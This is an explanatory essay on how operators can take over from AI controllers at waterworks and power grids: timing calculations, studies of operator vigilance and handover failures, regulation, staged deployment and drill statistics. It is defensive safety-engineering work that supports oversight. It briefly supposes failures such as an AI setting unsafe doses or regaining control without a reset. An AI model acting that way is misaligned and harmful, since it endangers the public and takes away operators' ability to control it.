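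The depth of the analysis depends on the time available and the complexity of the task. If staff have several hours for a simple task, a short justification may be enough. If they have tens of minutes at most and the task is complicated, the analysis has to be much more rigorous, and it may be impossible to show that the plan works. The plant can then make the job quicker, for instance by storing tools where staff will need them or assigning more people. Otherwise it needs protection that does not rely on people.

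The guidance also expects the people who carry out these actions to have no competing duties, such as fighting the fire. A small waterworks may have one operator at night, who could be dealing with a burst main when the AI fails. The utility has to include that delay in the calculation or name someone else. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also cites replacing automatic actions with manual ones as an example of a change that can call for a human-factors review, which examines what the change demands of the people involved. Making an operator the backup for an AI deserves similar attention.

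### The invented works, minute by minute

Suppose the AI cuts the chlorine dose from 1.5 to 0.5 mg/L at 02:00, and the limits on its commands have failed. The water normally uses up 0.5 mg/L of chlorine, so almost none remains to kill pathogens.

| Time | What happens | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|
| 02:05 | An analyser just after the injection point raises an alarm | 5 |
| 02:08 | The operator acknowledges it | 3 |
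| 02:18 | The operator finds the cause and decides to suspend the AI | 10 |
| 02:20 | The operator switches to the fixed dose | 2 |
| 02:25 | The dose settles at 1.5 mg/L | 5 |

The time required is 25 minutes. If the water moved through the contact tank in exactly the order it entered, the first under-dosed water would leave at 03:00, 35 minutes after the dose had recovered.

The operator still needs those 35 minutes, however. Water enters the tank at 30 cubic metres a minute, so 750 cubic metres of under-dosed water are already inside when the dose recovers. To keep that water from reaching the town, the operator must act by 03:00, either by starting to add chlorine at the tank outlet or by closing the outlet and supplying the town from storage.

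Real tanks leave less time. If poor mixing lets the first water out after 30 minutes, the operator has 5 minutes left to deal with the 750 cubic metres. A baffling factor of 0.3 would cut the 30 minutes to 18, so some under-dosed water would be leaving by 02:18, when the operator has only just finished diagnosing the fault. A tracer test therefore also helps set the deadline for human intervention.

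Diagnosis is the longest step in the timeline, but the operator can postpone it. Because an unnecessary switch to the fixed dose does so little harm, the operating procedure can tell staff to press the button as soon as the alarm sounds and look for the cause afterwards. Similarly, under the nuclear guidance, staff take "preventive" actions as soon as they know there is a fire, without further diagnosis, but take "reactive" ones only after working out what has gone wrong. The utility could also let the alarm switch the dose automatically.

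The table shows how many minutes remain, once the dose has recovered, to treat or divert the under-dosed water.

| Response | Dose recovers after | Under-dosed water | Perfect flow (60 min) | Poor mixing (30 min) | Baffling factor 0.3 (18 min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose, then switch | 25 min | 750 m³ | 35 | 5 | 7 too late |
| Switch, then diagnose | 15 min | 450 m³ | 45 | 15 | 3 |
| Automatic switch | 10 min | 300 m³ | 50 | 20 | 8 |

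The factor of two can now be used to test the whole job. Suppose a lone operator confirms that the dose has recovered and then takes 10 minutes to start a standby chlorine pump at the outlet. In the original sequence, restoring the dose takes 20 minutes from the alarm, so the whole job takes 30. Even with perfect flow, only 55 minutes remain after the alarm. The plan is feasible because 30 minutes fits within that limit, but it fails the reliability test because twice that time is 60 minutes.

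If the operator switches first, the whole job takes 20 minutes, or 40 with the margin, and passes. With poor mixing, only 25 minutes remain after the alarm, so the job is feasible but not reliable. At a baffling factor of 0.3, only 13 minutes remain, so the job is impossible. Unless its engineers improved the tank, that waterworks would need an automatic switch and an automatic way to hold back or treat the water.

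All these figures depend on the analyser being near the injection point. A sensor at the tank outlet cannot detect the fault until under-dosed water reaches it, leaving no time to act before that water enters the supply. Even with perfect flow and an instant alarm at 03:00, the dose would not recover until 03:20. By then, 600 cubic metres of under-dosed water would have left for the town and another 1,800 would be in the tank. An outlet sensor is useful as a final check, but it cannot be the main alarm for this fault.

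The minutes in the timeline are invented, so a utility should measure its own. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues note in *Managing the unexpected* (2025) that process plants already log operators' manual interventions but rarely analyse them. A year of alarm records could show how long operators take to acknowledge an alarm at 2 a.m., and the slowest responses matter more here than the average.

### Three seconds on a power grid

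A sudden loss of generation leaves far less time. For example, a 50 Hz grid might have 30 gigawatts of rated generating capacity and an inertia constant of 4 seconds, which means that its spinning machines store as much energy as they would deliver in 4 seconds at rated output. If the grid loses 1.5 gigawatts of generation, the missing power comes out of that stored energy, so the machines slow down and the frequency falls with them.

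Before anything responds, the frequency falls at this rate:

(power lost × normal frequency) ÷ (2 × inertia constant × rated capacity) = (1.5 × 50) ÷ (2 × 4 × 30) ≈ 0.31 Hz per second

At that rate the frequency reaches 49.0 Hz in about 3.2 seconds. Grids in continental Europe start disconnecting customers automatically at around this level, to stop the fall before generators trip as well. In practice the frequency would fall more slowly, because generator governors start to respond and some motors draw less power as they slow. But no operator could read an alarm, diagnose the loss and choose a remedy in a few seconds. The waterworks operator needs three minutes just to acknowledge an alarm, which is more than 50 times as long as 3.2 seconds.

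Automatic protection therefore has to act, and people have to prepare beforehand. They can set the protection, keep enough generation in reserve and check the AI's schedule before it takes effect. The schedule needs checking because it can change the time available. If the AI schedules fewer spinning machines and more solar power, which normally adds no inertia, the inertia constant might drop to 2 seconds. The same loss would then bring the frequency to 49.0 Hz in 1.6 seconds. An operator can reject such a schedule hours ahead but cannot compensate for it after the generation is lost.

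Other grid problems develop slowly enough for people to handle. An overloaded line heats up and sags, and protection equipment disconnects it after some minutes. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the time an action needs from such a deadline and calls the result the "Last Time To Decide". If a line will disconnect in 20 minutes and a standby generator needs 12 minutes to relieve it, the operator has 8 minutes to decide. If the AI displays its recommendation after 9 minutes, the generator can no longer relieve the line in time.

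A control-room display could show this countdown beside each remedy, because they expire at different times. In the example, the generator is no longer an option after 8 minutes, but disconnecting some customers, which might take one minute, remains possible until minute 19. An operator who waits for more certainty may be left with only the harshest remedy.

### People who supervise automation

Estimates of diagnosis time can be too short if they come from people who were already paying close attention. Someone who has watched an AI run smoothly for months may take longer. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* describes this as the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who supervise automation that rarely fails become less able to predict what it will do. When it fails, they may struggle to find the cause and choose the right response.

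In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) measured the delay by having 204 students work as air traffic controllers in a simulation. For half of them, the automation only highlighted aircraft at the same height on converging paths, and the students decided whether to intervene. For the other half, it resolved conflicts by itself. In both groups, the automation failed on 6 of 30 conflicts, which the students then had to notice and resolve by hand.

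Students with the more powerful automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it had missed, though they did not miss significantly more of these conflicts themselves. But the students who did more of the work themselves intervened more often when there was no conflict.

A 12-second delay hardly matters for chlorine dosing, but it is almost four times the total time available in the grid example. The delay in a real control room could be much longer. The simulated automation failed on one conflict in five, so the students had good reason to stay alert, whereas a utility's AI might work for months between failures. But professional operators know their plant far better than students know a simulation, which could shorten the delay.

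Griffiths and colleagues also asked the students every three minutes how they felt. A student whose workload was one point above their own average on a ten-point scale was 1.75 times less likely to resolve a missed conflict. Fatigue had a similar but smaller effect. A utility therefore can't solve the problem just by giving operators more to do, because overloaded people miss failures too. The researchers' earlier study had linked rising trust to slower takeovers, but the new one found no such link, and it associated rising trust with catching more failures. Operators' stated trust in the AI is therefore a poor guide to how they will perform.

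Over-reliance can also affect people who review every recommendation. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which the AI explained its recommendations. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong, and their decisions were no more accurate than when they saw only its answer and stated confidence. An explanation on the dosing screen might therefore make an operator more likely to accept a bad dose. An independent chlorine reading is more useful because it can contradict the AI.

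The same paper argues that a test of oversight has to measure both whether people catch the AI's errors and whether they leave its correct output alone. An operator who rejected every dose would catch every error but still be a poor supervisor. At the works, a trial could mix ten bad doses with ninety good ones and count how many bad doses operators accept and how many good ones they reject.

In *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*, Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025) regard an inadequate transfer of control between machine and person as a major hazard of automation. They cite a 2010 incident at Arkansas Nuclear One, a US power station, where a control rod was not properly switched from automatic to manual control and reactor power rose rapidly within about 40 seconds.

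The paper lists ways in which a handover can go wrong, several of which would affect the timeline at the works:

- The machine asks for help too late, when the process has already reached a critical phase.
- The machine stops watching for danger before the person has finished taking over.
- The person takes over without understanding the current state of the plant.
- The person starts to take over but does not finish.

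The list comes from a hazard analysis, so it does not show how often each failure happens. Its second item is easy to overlook. If suspending the doser also silences the AI's fault monitor, the plant loses a source of warnings just when the operator is busiest. The monitor should keep running until the operator confirms control, provided that it cannot send commands.

### When the alarms fail

The blackout of 14 August 2003 shows that operators can lose time to act when their alarms fail. It cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The joint US-Canadian task force found that the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working shortly after 14:14. The operators did not know this, and took the absence of alarms as a sign that little was wrong.

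Between 15:05 and 15:41, three of the utility's major lines touched trees and disconnected. Neighbouring operators and others phoned to report problems, but the utility's control-room operators did not connect the reports. Computer staff restarted a failed server without checking with the operators that the alarms were working again. The operators did not begin to realise that their computer system had failed until about 15:42. At 16:06 another major line disconnected, and the failure spread across the region within about seven minutes.

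The outage began to spread uncontrollably about an hour after the first of those lines was lost, a period similar to the nominal hour in the contact tank. Detecting the problem took the first 37 minutes, and the operators did not finish diagnosing it in the remaining 24. The task force concluded that disconnecting about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:06 could still have prevented the blackout. That would have left many people without power, but far fewer than the 50 million the blackout affected.

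FirstEnergy's software was not AI, but the same failure could happen at a utility whose AI has an excellent stop button, because an operator has no reason to press it if the screen looks normal. Alarm systems therefore need a regular check that they are working, such as a test signal sent every minute to a separate device that sounds if the signal stops. Operators should also learn to check an unusually quiet screen, particularly when people outside the control room are reporting trouble.

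### Stops that nobody used

Stop mechanisms also often went unused in the 1,213 incidents that Perez analysed. Two language models from rival companies classified the incidents separately, using rules he had fixed in advance.

| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Something stopped the system | 241 |
| A stop was available, but nobody used it | 340 |
| A stop was possible but did not exist, mainly for lack of legal authority | 506 |
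| A stop was possible but did not exist, mainly for lack of technology | 126 |
| **Total** | **1,213** |

Nothing stopped the system in the other 972 incidents, about 80% of the total, although somebody could have stopped it in 340 of them. Perez counts legal powers as available stops, such as a regulator's power to suspend a service, so the 340 are not all cases of an operator failing to use a control. Most of the 241 successful stops were decisions by companies, courts or agencies, and only 32 were technical cut-offs that worked in real time.

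An example from outside the database shows that people can fail to use even a simple stop. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. People walked past for more than 20 minutes before a transit employee pressed the marked stop button. He died ten days later. Unlike control-room operators, the passers-by had no training and no responsibility for the escalator, but the case suggests that someone needs to see using the stop as their job.

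Perez counted 51 technical gaps and 13 legal ones among the physical harms where a stop was possible but did not exist. One technical example is a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry that its cameras had not distinguished from the bright sky. The driver needed no legal authority to brake, but a stop would have required a system that recognised the danger and reacted in time, which nobody had built. Many physical harms probably involve technical gaps like this because they happen quickly, whereas a biased scoring system can remain in use for years while courts and agencies decide whether to intervene.

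A utility's AI can cause sudden harm, like the car crash, by sending a wrong breaker command, or gradual harm, like the scoring system, by setting a chemical dose slightly too low for months. However, 18 of the 51 technical gaps involved chatbots and similar systems, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice, while 15 involved vehicles and 9 involved robots.

The study has other limits. The database contains only reported incidents, and a stop that prevents harm is less likely to make the news, so the 80% figure is not the failure rate of stops in general. The two models agreed in about 80% of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop had been feasible, so the figure of 340 is less certain than the figure of 972. When Perez rechecked 24 mostly difficult cases on which the models had agreed, he changed 5. The breakdown by type of harm was exploratory,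 and there is no figure for how consistently the models separated legal gaps from technical ones.

### Does oversight mainly shift the blame?

Some critics think the human overseer's main function is to take responsibility when the machine fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) reviews research showing that people can rely too heavily on an AI even when they have formal authority over it. The system can affect what they pay attention to and how confident they feel, yet they remain responsible for the result.

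Working conditions can make this worse. In an opinion column, *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, McClune (2026) argues that the Act requires a person who can override the AI, while AI systems penalise the person who tries. She also cites a report that several contractors hired to grade OpenAI models' answers lost their jobs for using AI to do it. That work is very different from running a water plant, but it shows how reviewers with too much to check may hand the checking back to a machine.

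Better design also appears to help. Amazu and colleagues tested different kinds of control-room support with 92 volunteers, mostly chemical engineering students, in a simulated formaldehyde plant. In the hardest task, a cooling fault set off a flood of alarms, and for 18 minutes the participants had to keep the reactor from overheating. Those whose system filtered out less important alarms failed significantly less often than those with ordinary alarms. In the two easier tasks, which had no alarm flood, filtering made no significant difference to the failure rate.

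But the benefits were uneven. In the hardest task, the group with filtered alarms adjusted the cooling less accurately than the other group. Moving the written procedures from paper to the screen helped people respond faster in the simplest task, but did not significantly reduce failures in any of the three tasks. A utility should therefore test a new display on the fault it is meant to help with, under a realistic alarm load.

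Training can also lead operators to check automated advice more thoroughly. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people manage a simulated process with an automatic aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid make mistakes during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than the others, but they still did not check everything they should have. The experiment was small, but its method would be easy to copy at a waterworks, where trainers could include a few wrong dosing recommendations in a simulator session. Operators would also need regular drills to keep up the habit of checking.

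Designers can also give people more time. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a proposed grid assistant that warns operators in advance when its confidence in its actions is low. If the warning comes ten minutes before the AI reaches its limits, the operator can study the situation while the grid is still stable. This helps only if the AI can detect that it is nearing its limits, and a doser with a drifting analyser may set the wrong dose with complete confidence.

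None of these experiments shows that human oversight is good enough for a particular plant. They tested mostly students or small groups, and the improvements they found may still not be enough for people to act before the deadline. But they are evidence against the claim that oversight is only a way of shifting blame, since changes to alarms and training changed what people did.

The time calculation helps distinguish real oversight from nominal oversight. If ordinary night crews can repeatedly restore the dose and deal with the under-dosed water in half the time available, the operator is a real safeguard. If the tank allows 13 minutes for a 20-minute job, naming that operator as the overseer doesn't protect the public, though it may protect managers from blame. The same applies to an operator assigned to handle a frequency drop that takes three seconds.

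For each serious fault, a utility should write down how long people have to act, how long they need, and who approved the margin between the two. If an operator follows the procedure and still runs out of time, investigators can use this record to ask why the utility gave a person that job.

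## Proving before deployment that people can take over

The minutes in a takeover timeline are estimates until someone measures them. Before the AI at the invented waterworks gets control of the dose, the utility needs evidence that the stop removes the AI from control, that the fallback keeps the water safe for as long as it may have to run, and that the people on shift will do their part in time. Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others. For example, a technician who presses the red button a hundred times in an afternoon can show that the wiring works, but won't learn whether a lone operator would press it at 2 a.m.

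Someone also has to check the evidence, ideally someone who can reject the project without losing anything. AI law leaves most of this checking to the companies that supply the AI. Since the 1990s, drinking-water regulators in parts of the United States have had a stricter arrangement for ordinary automation.

### The EU: providers check their own work

Article 11 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to prepare a technical file before selling the system or putting it into service. Under Annex IV, the file must include an assessment of the human oversight the system needs, the foreseeable ways the system could endanger people, and test reports signed and dated by the responsible staff. Article 9 requires the provider to set its metrics and thresholds before testing. Otherwise, a provider could find that its system takes 40 seconds to stop and then set the acceptable limit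 at 45 seconds.

Authorities can demand this file, but the Act gives the utility no general right to see it. The utility receives the instructions for use instead. Under Article 13, these must describe the system's accuracy, the foreseeable conditions in which it may become dangerous, and the measures for human oversight. The dosing AI's instructions might warn that its predictions become unreliable when the river is very muddy. A careful utility would also require the signed test reports in the purchase contract, because instructions can describe a stop button without stating how often it failed in testing.

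The system must also pass a conformity assessment, which shows that it meets the Act's requirements. For critical infrastructure, Article 43 leaves this to the provider, without a notified body (an outside organisation that a government has approved to assess products). The provider checks its quality management, technical file and design process, then signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. The main exception is AI inside a product, such as certain machinery, for which EU product law already requires an outside assessment. Article 27 requires many public services to assess an AI system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, but it exempts critical infrastructure.

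There are reasons to let providers assess themselves: they know their software best, few outside assessors understand both machine learning and chlorine chemistry, and waiting for a certificate could delay the correction of a faulty model. But a provider that fails its own product's stop function loses a sale. An outside body would remove this conflict of interest, but probably not the larger problem that both kinds of assessment normally take place before the product reaches a particular plant. A successful takeover depends on that plant's contact tank, alarms and night staffing, so the utility has to run its own tests on site, whoever assessed the product.

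Article 60 allows a vendor to test an unfinished system at a working plant if the market surveillance authority approves the test plan. The trial can last six months, with an extension of up to six more. People must be able to reverse or disregard the AI's decisions.

Vendors do not have to do any of this until December 2027. The postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It covers sections 1 to 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The assessment procedure is in section 5, but the provider's duty to complete it is in section 3, so a vendor can sell a doser today without an assessment.

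### Korea: an assessment that companies must attempt

Korean operators must keep documents for five years showing that they took the required measures, which is easier than showing that the measures work. A job description that names the overseer might meet this requirement. A record of that overseer restoring the dose within 15 minutes in an unannounced drill would be much better evidence, and operators could keep it with the same documents.

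Article 35 of the AI Basic Act adds an impact assessment, in which a business operator examines beforehand how a high-impact product could affect people's basic rights. The operator must "make efforts" to carry out the assessment but need not complete it, and can do the work itself or hire someone else. According to the draft decree quoted in *인공지능 영향평가 가이드라인*, the assessment covers the people and rights at risk, the social and economic effects, and how people use the system. It also includes the indicators and method, measures to prevent, reduce or repair harm, and a plan for any improvements.

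The guideline recommends a new assessment when the core functions or the affected people change significantly. For products offered before 22 January 2026, the company decides whether to do an assessment. Keeping and publishing the results are voluntary.

For each risk scenario, the guideline's form has boxes for the scale, duration and likelihood of the harm, and a column for the measures in place. The operator of the invented doser might describe a drifting analyser that causes under-dosing, name the rights to life and health, and tick "very high" for scale and "low" for likelihood. But the operator can complete the form without testing the stop. The guideline's hospital example lists simply "human in the loop" as one of the measures against a fatal misjudgement. A reader who saw the same words on the doser's form could not tell whether the human has 13 or 43 minutes to act.

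The guideline's three longer worked examples cover recruitment, face-swapping videos and the marking of students' work, not physical plants. A UNESCO assessment that the guideline reproduces for comparison is more useful here because it has a field for describing the extreme cases in which the system must stop immediately. A waterworks could add that field to its own form and record the measured takeover times beside it.

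Vendors have a commercial reason to do the assessment properly. Article 35 requires state bodies to give priority consideration to products that have been through one, and many waterworks are public. A public buyer that asks for the assessment can also ask for the takeover results.

### Water plants that already run with nobody on site

In the United States, planned NIST guidance on AI in critical infrastructure is meant to support rigorous testing and validation, as Sheh and Stanley explain, but it doesn't set pass marks yet. The Ten States Standards, which state and provincial health and environment officials around the Great Lakes publish for the design of waterworks, offer a more concrete model. They include a policy, first adopted in 1997, on surface-water plants that run automatically and unattended (Great Lakes-Upper Mississippi River Board, 2012). The policy concerns conventional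 automation, but the regulator has the same worry that the controls may fail when nobody is watching.

Minnesota Department of Health's *10 States Standards* page lists the 2022 edition as current, so designers should work from it. But New York's rules still named the 2012 edition, which contains the requirements described here, in March 2024, according to New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' *Appendix 5-A*.

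The policy first requires an engineering report that identifies every critical feature of the plant and the conditions that should shut it down. Every major alarm must trigger an automatic shutdown, and the control system may not restart the plant by itself. Staff must be able to operate all equipment and processes manually. A certified operator must be on standby at all times, able to control the plant remotely and reach it within a reasonable time, and must visit at least once a day. The utility must also store enough treated water to meet demand and CT requirements while production is interrupted.

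The owner must then demonstrate that all this works by running the plant under its automatic controls for at least six months, with a certified operator on duty. During that time, staff carry out challenge tests on each critical component. They deliberately create a fault, or the signal of one, and check that the right alarm and response follow. The final plan must identify and address the problems and alarms that occurred.

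Wisconsin law has similar requirements. The Wisconsin Administrative Code's *Unattended water treatment plant operation* lists eight kinds of alarm for plants that treat acute contaminants, including one for a chemical feed above or below its intended range, the fault a bad dosing AI would cause. It also requires a manual override for every treatment function. A supplier that uses surface water must submit the alarms from its six-month demonstration with its request to run unattended, so the regulator sees what went wrong as well as the supplier's view that the plant is ready.

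California is stricter with plants that turn wastewater directly into drinking water. *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 22 § 64669.35* requires an operator to be on site whenever such a plant is running, and the owner can apply to relax this only after 12 months. Even then, an operator must be able to take physical control within an hour, or sooner if the operations plan sets a shorter period. At the invented works, an hour would be too long, so a legal maximum like this can't replace the plant's own time calculation.

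Unattended operation isn't unusual. A plant in Falmouth, Massachusetts, which can treat 8.4 million US gallons a day (about 32,000 cubic metres), has no operators present for most of each day and one person on call, according to TPO's *Advanced Instruments, an Expert Staff* (2023). It is the core of a system that serves 33,000 people year-round and more than 100,000 in summer.

The Ten States policy needs two changes before it suits a dosing AI. First, a fault in the AI should trigger automatic plant shutdown only if the fallback to a fixed dose cannot handle it. Second, the demonstration should cover every season. A conventional control program follows the same rules until someone edits it, but an AI may behave differently in water unlike its training data. Six months from April to September would give no evidence about cold winter water, in which chlorine works more slowly. California's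 12 months would cover each season once, and a retrained model should repeat at least part of the demonstration.

### Five stages between the drawing board and control

A utility can gather the evidence in stages, giving the AI more influence over the plant only after people have shown in the previous stage that they can cope with its failures. The values in this table are for the invented works, and another plant would set its own.

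| Stage | Start when | Pass when | Go back when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Engineers have listed everything the AI can read or change | Every serious fault has an alarm, a response and twice the time people need | A fault leaves too little time: redesign the controls or the tank |
| Simulation with injected faults | The simulator reproduces last year's storms and the delay in the tank | No water below 0.5 mg/L leaves for the town, and crews finish in half the time available | A fault gets past both the limits and the crew: repeat the hazard analysis |
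| Shadow mode | The simulation has passed and the AI cannot send commands | Engineers can explain every out-of-range dose over three months that include a storm | A dose has no explanation, or the AI misses a data fault: return to simulation |
| Advice only | Operators have training and a chlorine reading independent of the AI | Crews reject at least 95% of planted bad doses and can still work out a dose by hand | Crews accept too many bad doses: change the display or training and repeat |
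| Closed loop, narrow limits | The stop has passed on the installed equipment and an extra operator is on site | Six months pass without a failed takeover | A stop fails, or the AI regains control without a reset: suspend the trial and return to simulation |

In the hazard analysis, engineers work out what happens if each command the AI can send is wrong, late, missing or stuck at an old value. They do the same for the handover to a person. The list of handover failures from Mascherona and colleagues, such as a person who starts to take over but does not finish, is a good source of cases to check. Some of the analysts should come from outside the AI's development team, and at least one should have worked night shifts at the plant.

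Engineers then use the simulation to test how crews handle those hazards. They might make the analyser read 0.4 mg/L too high, freeze the model while its last value keeps arriving, or raise the inflow just after the operator has suspended the AI. Real crews should sit at the simulated controls without knowing which fault is coming or when. Engineers should check the simulator before these tests, for example by feeding it the weather and flows from a past storm. If the simulated residual does not match the plant's records, a crew's success in the simulator is little evidence that it could take over at the plant.

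Shadow mode uses live data, so it exposes the AI to fouled sensors and odd conditions that simulators leave out. But the AI's decisions never affect the water, so shadow mode can hide serious control faults. Suppose the AI adjusts the dose according to the residual at the tank outlet, which takes 60 minutes to respond. The residual is slightly low, and the right correction is 0.1 mg/L. In closed loop, an AI that ignored the delay would add 0.1 mg/L every ten minutes, raising the dose six times, from 1.5 to 2.1 mg/L, before the first increase showed. In shadow mode, an operator makes the single correction and the AI keeps suggesting 0.1 mg/L more than the dose in use, which looks harmless in a log.

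At the advice stage, the test covers the operators as much as the AI. Trainers should plant incorrect dose recommendations on a training copy of the screen, never on one an operator is using to treat real water. Crews also need regular shifts without AI advice to keep up their manual skills.

For the first closed-loop trial, engineers could restrict the AI to doses between 1.4 and 1.6 mg/L. In normal water, the lowest of these doses leaves a residual of 0.9 mg/L and a nominal CT of 54, compared with a CT of 42 at the ordinary lower limit of 1.2 mg/L. A failed takeover within this range would do little harm, so crews can practise on the live plant. Engineers can then widen the range in steps, with crews practising takeovers at each step. Doses for storm water need separate evidence, because a crew that copes well in clear water may struggle when chlorine demand is changing quickly.

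Someone other than the project manager needs to set the pass criteria before any results arrive, because after a year of work and heavy spending it becomes tempting to explain away a failed drill as a training issue.

### The Right-to-Override proposal

These stages leave the decision with the utility and its regulator. Mushkani (2025), in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, would give residents and civic bodies a formal part in it. The proposal covers automated control of electricity supply, public buildings and traffic signals, and has three levels:

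- **Operator stop:** A duty engineer can pause the AI for up to four hours because of an immediate risk.
- **Municipal pause:** A designated city official can pause it for up to 72 hours when a measure of fairness, accessibility or service quality crosses an agreed threshold.
- **Civic board hold:** A standing board with community members can suspend it for up to 30 days when the harm is serious and persistent.

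Any resident can request an override, but the two longer overrides need a decision from the official or the board. The system may switch only to a fallback that engineers have already validated.

A fallback that works for four hours may be useless for 30 days. At the invented works, a fixed dose could cover an operator stop in stable weather, but a month-long hold would need a conventional controller, or people to adjust the dose whenever the river changes. Whoever grants the power to stop the AI for a given period has to make sure that somebody has tested the fallback for that long. Reaching the four-hour limit should trigger a review or a longer suspension, rather than automatically returning control to the AI.

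The accompanying audit method starts by defining roles, protected services and fallbacks. Staff and community groups then walk through scenarios, run the AI in shadow mode and rehearse overrides in a tabletop exercise. The city signs off the system and publishes its reasons before the AI goes live. The worksheet records the results of the fallback and shadow-mode tests and, unusually, any dissent among the participants. A utility could easily record dissent too, and if a night operator thinks the alarm is too quiet, that objection should reach the person who signs off the system.

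One of the proposal's main triggers is a disparity ratio, which compares how much harm two groups suffer relative to their needs. If a power shortage cuts 12% of the electricity that medically vulnerable customers need and 10% of everyone else's, the ratio is 1.2, the suggested threshold. Mushkani simulated a day of power cuts with this trigger. Without an override, the vulnerable group lost 49.72 megawatt-hours and the others lost 26.78, a ratio of 5.61 after adjusting for their different demand. With the override, the total loss was the same, but the vulnerable group lost 14.22 megawatt-hours and the others lost 62.29, which reduced the ratio to 0.69.

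In a simulated community centre, an override prevented two cold hours for older visitors and used 77 extra kilowatt-hours, about 1% of the building's energy use that day. At simulated traffic lights, the median wait for pedestrians fell from 90.4 to 55.9 seconds, while the average delay for vehicles rose by 6 seconds.

These results are less impressive than they look. The original power controller implicitly disadvantaged vulnerable customers, and the fallback was designed to protect them, so an improvement was almost guaranteed. The data were synthetic. City staff and community organisations helped choose the measures and tried out the escalation rules in tabletop exercises, but they supplied no operating records and endorsed none of the thresholds. There has been no field trial and no water case. The simulations switch to the fallback by rule, so they do not show whether a person would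 notice the problem and act in time.

Mushkani also offers a proof that if the fallback keeps the ratio within its cap at every step, the ratio for the whole period stays within the cap. This holds if the two groups' demand stays in the same proportion, but not in general. Suppose vulnerable customers need 90 megawatt-hours in the first hour and 10 in the second, while the others need 10 and then 90. The fallback cuts everyone by half in the first hour and cuts nobody in the second. The ratio does not exceed 1 in either hour, but over both hours the vulnerable customers lose 45% of their electricity and the others lose 5%, a ratio of 9. A utility that wants to limit unfairness over a day has to monitor the daily total.

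### What a run of successes proves

Completing 20 takeover drills without a failure would not prove that crews at the invented works can take over reliably. Crews who fail an average of one takeover in ten would still complete 20 drills without a failure about 12% of the time.

If the true failure rate is p and the drills are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a claim that the rate is at most p with 95% confidence, n has to be large enough to bring this chance down to 5% or less. For a 5% failure rate, 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.049, so 59 clean drills are enough. For a 1% rate, 0.99²⁹⁹ is about 0.0495, so it takes 299. As a rough guide, n clean drills support a failure rate of at most 3/n. A single failure raises the number considerably:

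| Highest failure rate supported | Drills needed with no failures | Drills needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

If a plant's staff have to take over from its AI four times a year, a 5% failure rate means one failed takeover every five years on average, and a 1% rate means one every 25 years. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5% takes 59 drills without a failure, or about seven months at two drills a week. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299, or nearly three years. A six-month demonstration with one live takeover a week gives 26 takeovers, which can only show that the rate is below about 11%, even if all of them succeed. Most utilities will therefore need a simulator to run enough drills, and a smaller set of live takeovers to check that the simulator results aren't too optimistic.

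The 95% means that crews with a failure rate of 5% or more would produce such a clean run less than one time in twenty, not that there is a 95% chance the crews are good enough.

Easy drills can make the calculation worthless. Suppose a fifth of real faults happen in difficult conditions, such as a storm at night, and crews fail half of those but never fail an easy one. Their true failure rate is 10%. If all 59 drills take place on calm weekday mornings, the crews will pass every one, however often the utility repeats the exercise. If 12 of the 59 are difficult, the chance of passing them all falls to about 1 in 4,000. The drills have to resemble the faults expected at the plant, including the difficult ones.

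Repeating drills with the same people causes a similar problem. If one of five crews never learned the procedure, drills with the other four will never reveal it. By the tenth drill on the same analyser fault, a crew is demonstrating its memory. The utility should vary the fault, hour and crew, and give no warning. When a drill fails, staff should correct the cause before starting the count again, because a team that only restarts the count will eventually reach 59 by luck. They should also keep the failed attempt on record.

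Recording only whether crews pass or fail a takeover drill discards useful information. If the limit is 43 minutes, a utility has better evidence that crews can take over in time when they all finish within 19 minutes than when they all finish at minute 42, although every drill counts as a pass in both cases. Recording times lets a utility learn more from fewer drills, particularly about which conditions slow people down.

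### How real systems came into service

Public accounts of deployments report much more about savings than about operators taking over. K-water introduced autonomous operation through a pilot at Hwaseong, which the World Economic Forum later added to its "Global Lighthouse" list of advanced industrial sites. Blue Dot Network's *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, a case study from an infrastructure certification scheme, credits the project with cutting electricity use by 10%, chemical use by 14% and maintenance costs by 33%.

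Only one of the seven headline figures, a 75% cut in the time taken to respond to risks, has much to do with intervention. That cut could come from faster operators or faster machines, and it does not measure whether staff can run the works after the AI has stopped. Results of override tests at Hwaseong do not appear to be public. K-water may well have done such tests, since a pilot would be the natural time for them, but other utilities cannot learn from them without access to the results.

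The Korean wastewater company SK ecoplant has announced a move from advisory AI to closed-loop control. Its earlier AI only suggested settings to operators. After in-house trials at a treatment plant in 2024, the company said the AI would choose and carry out settings without operator intervention, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Ecoplant "AI Efficiently Manages Water Treatment Facilities and Incinerators"*. Wastewater treatment allows more room for error than drinking water, but a Korean public research institute announced in December 2025 that it had demonstrated autonomous control of drinking-water treatment too, as reported in Asia Business Daily's *Maintaining Tap Water Quality with Fewer Chemicals*.

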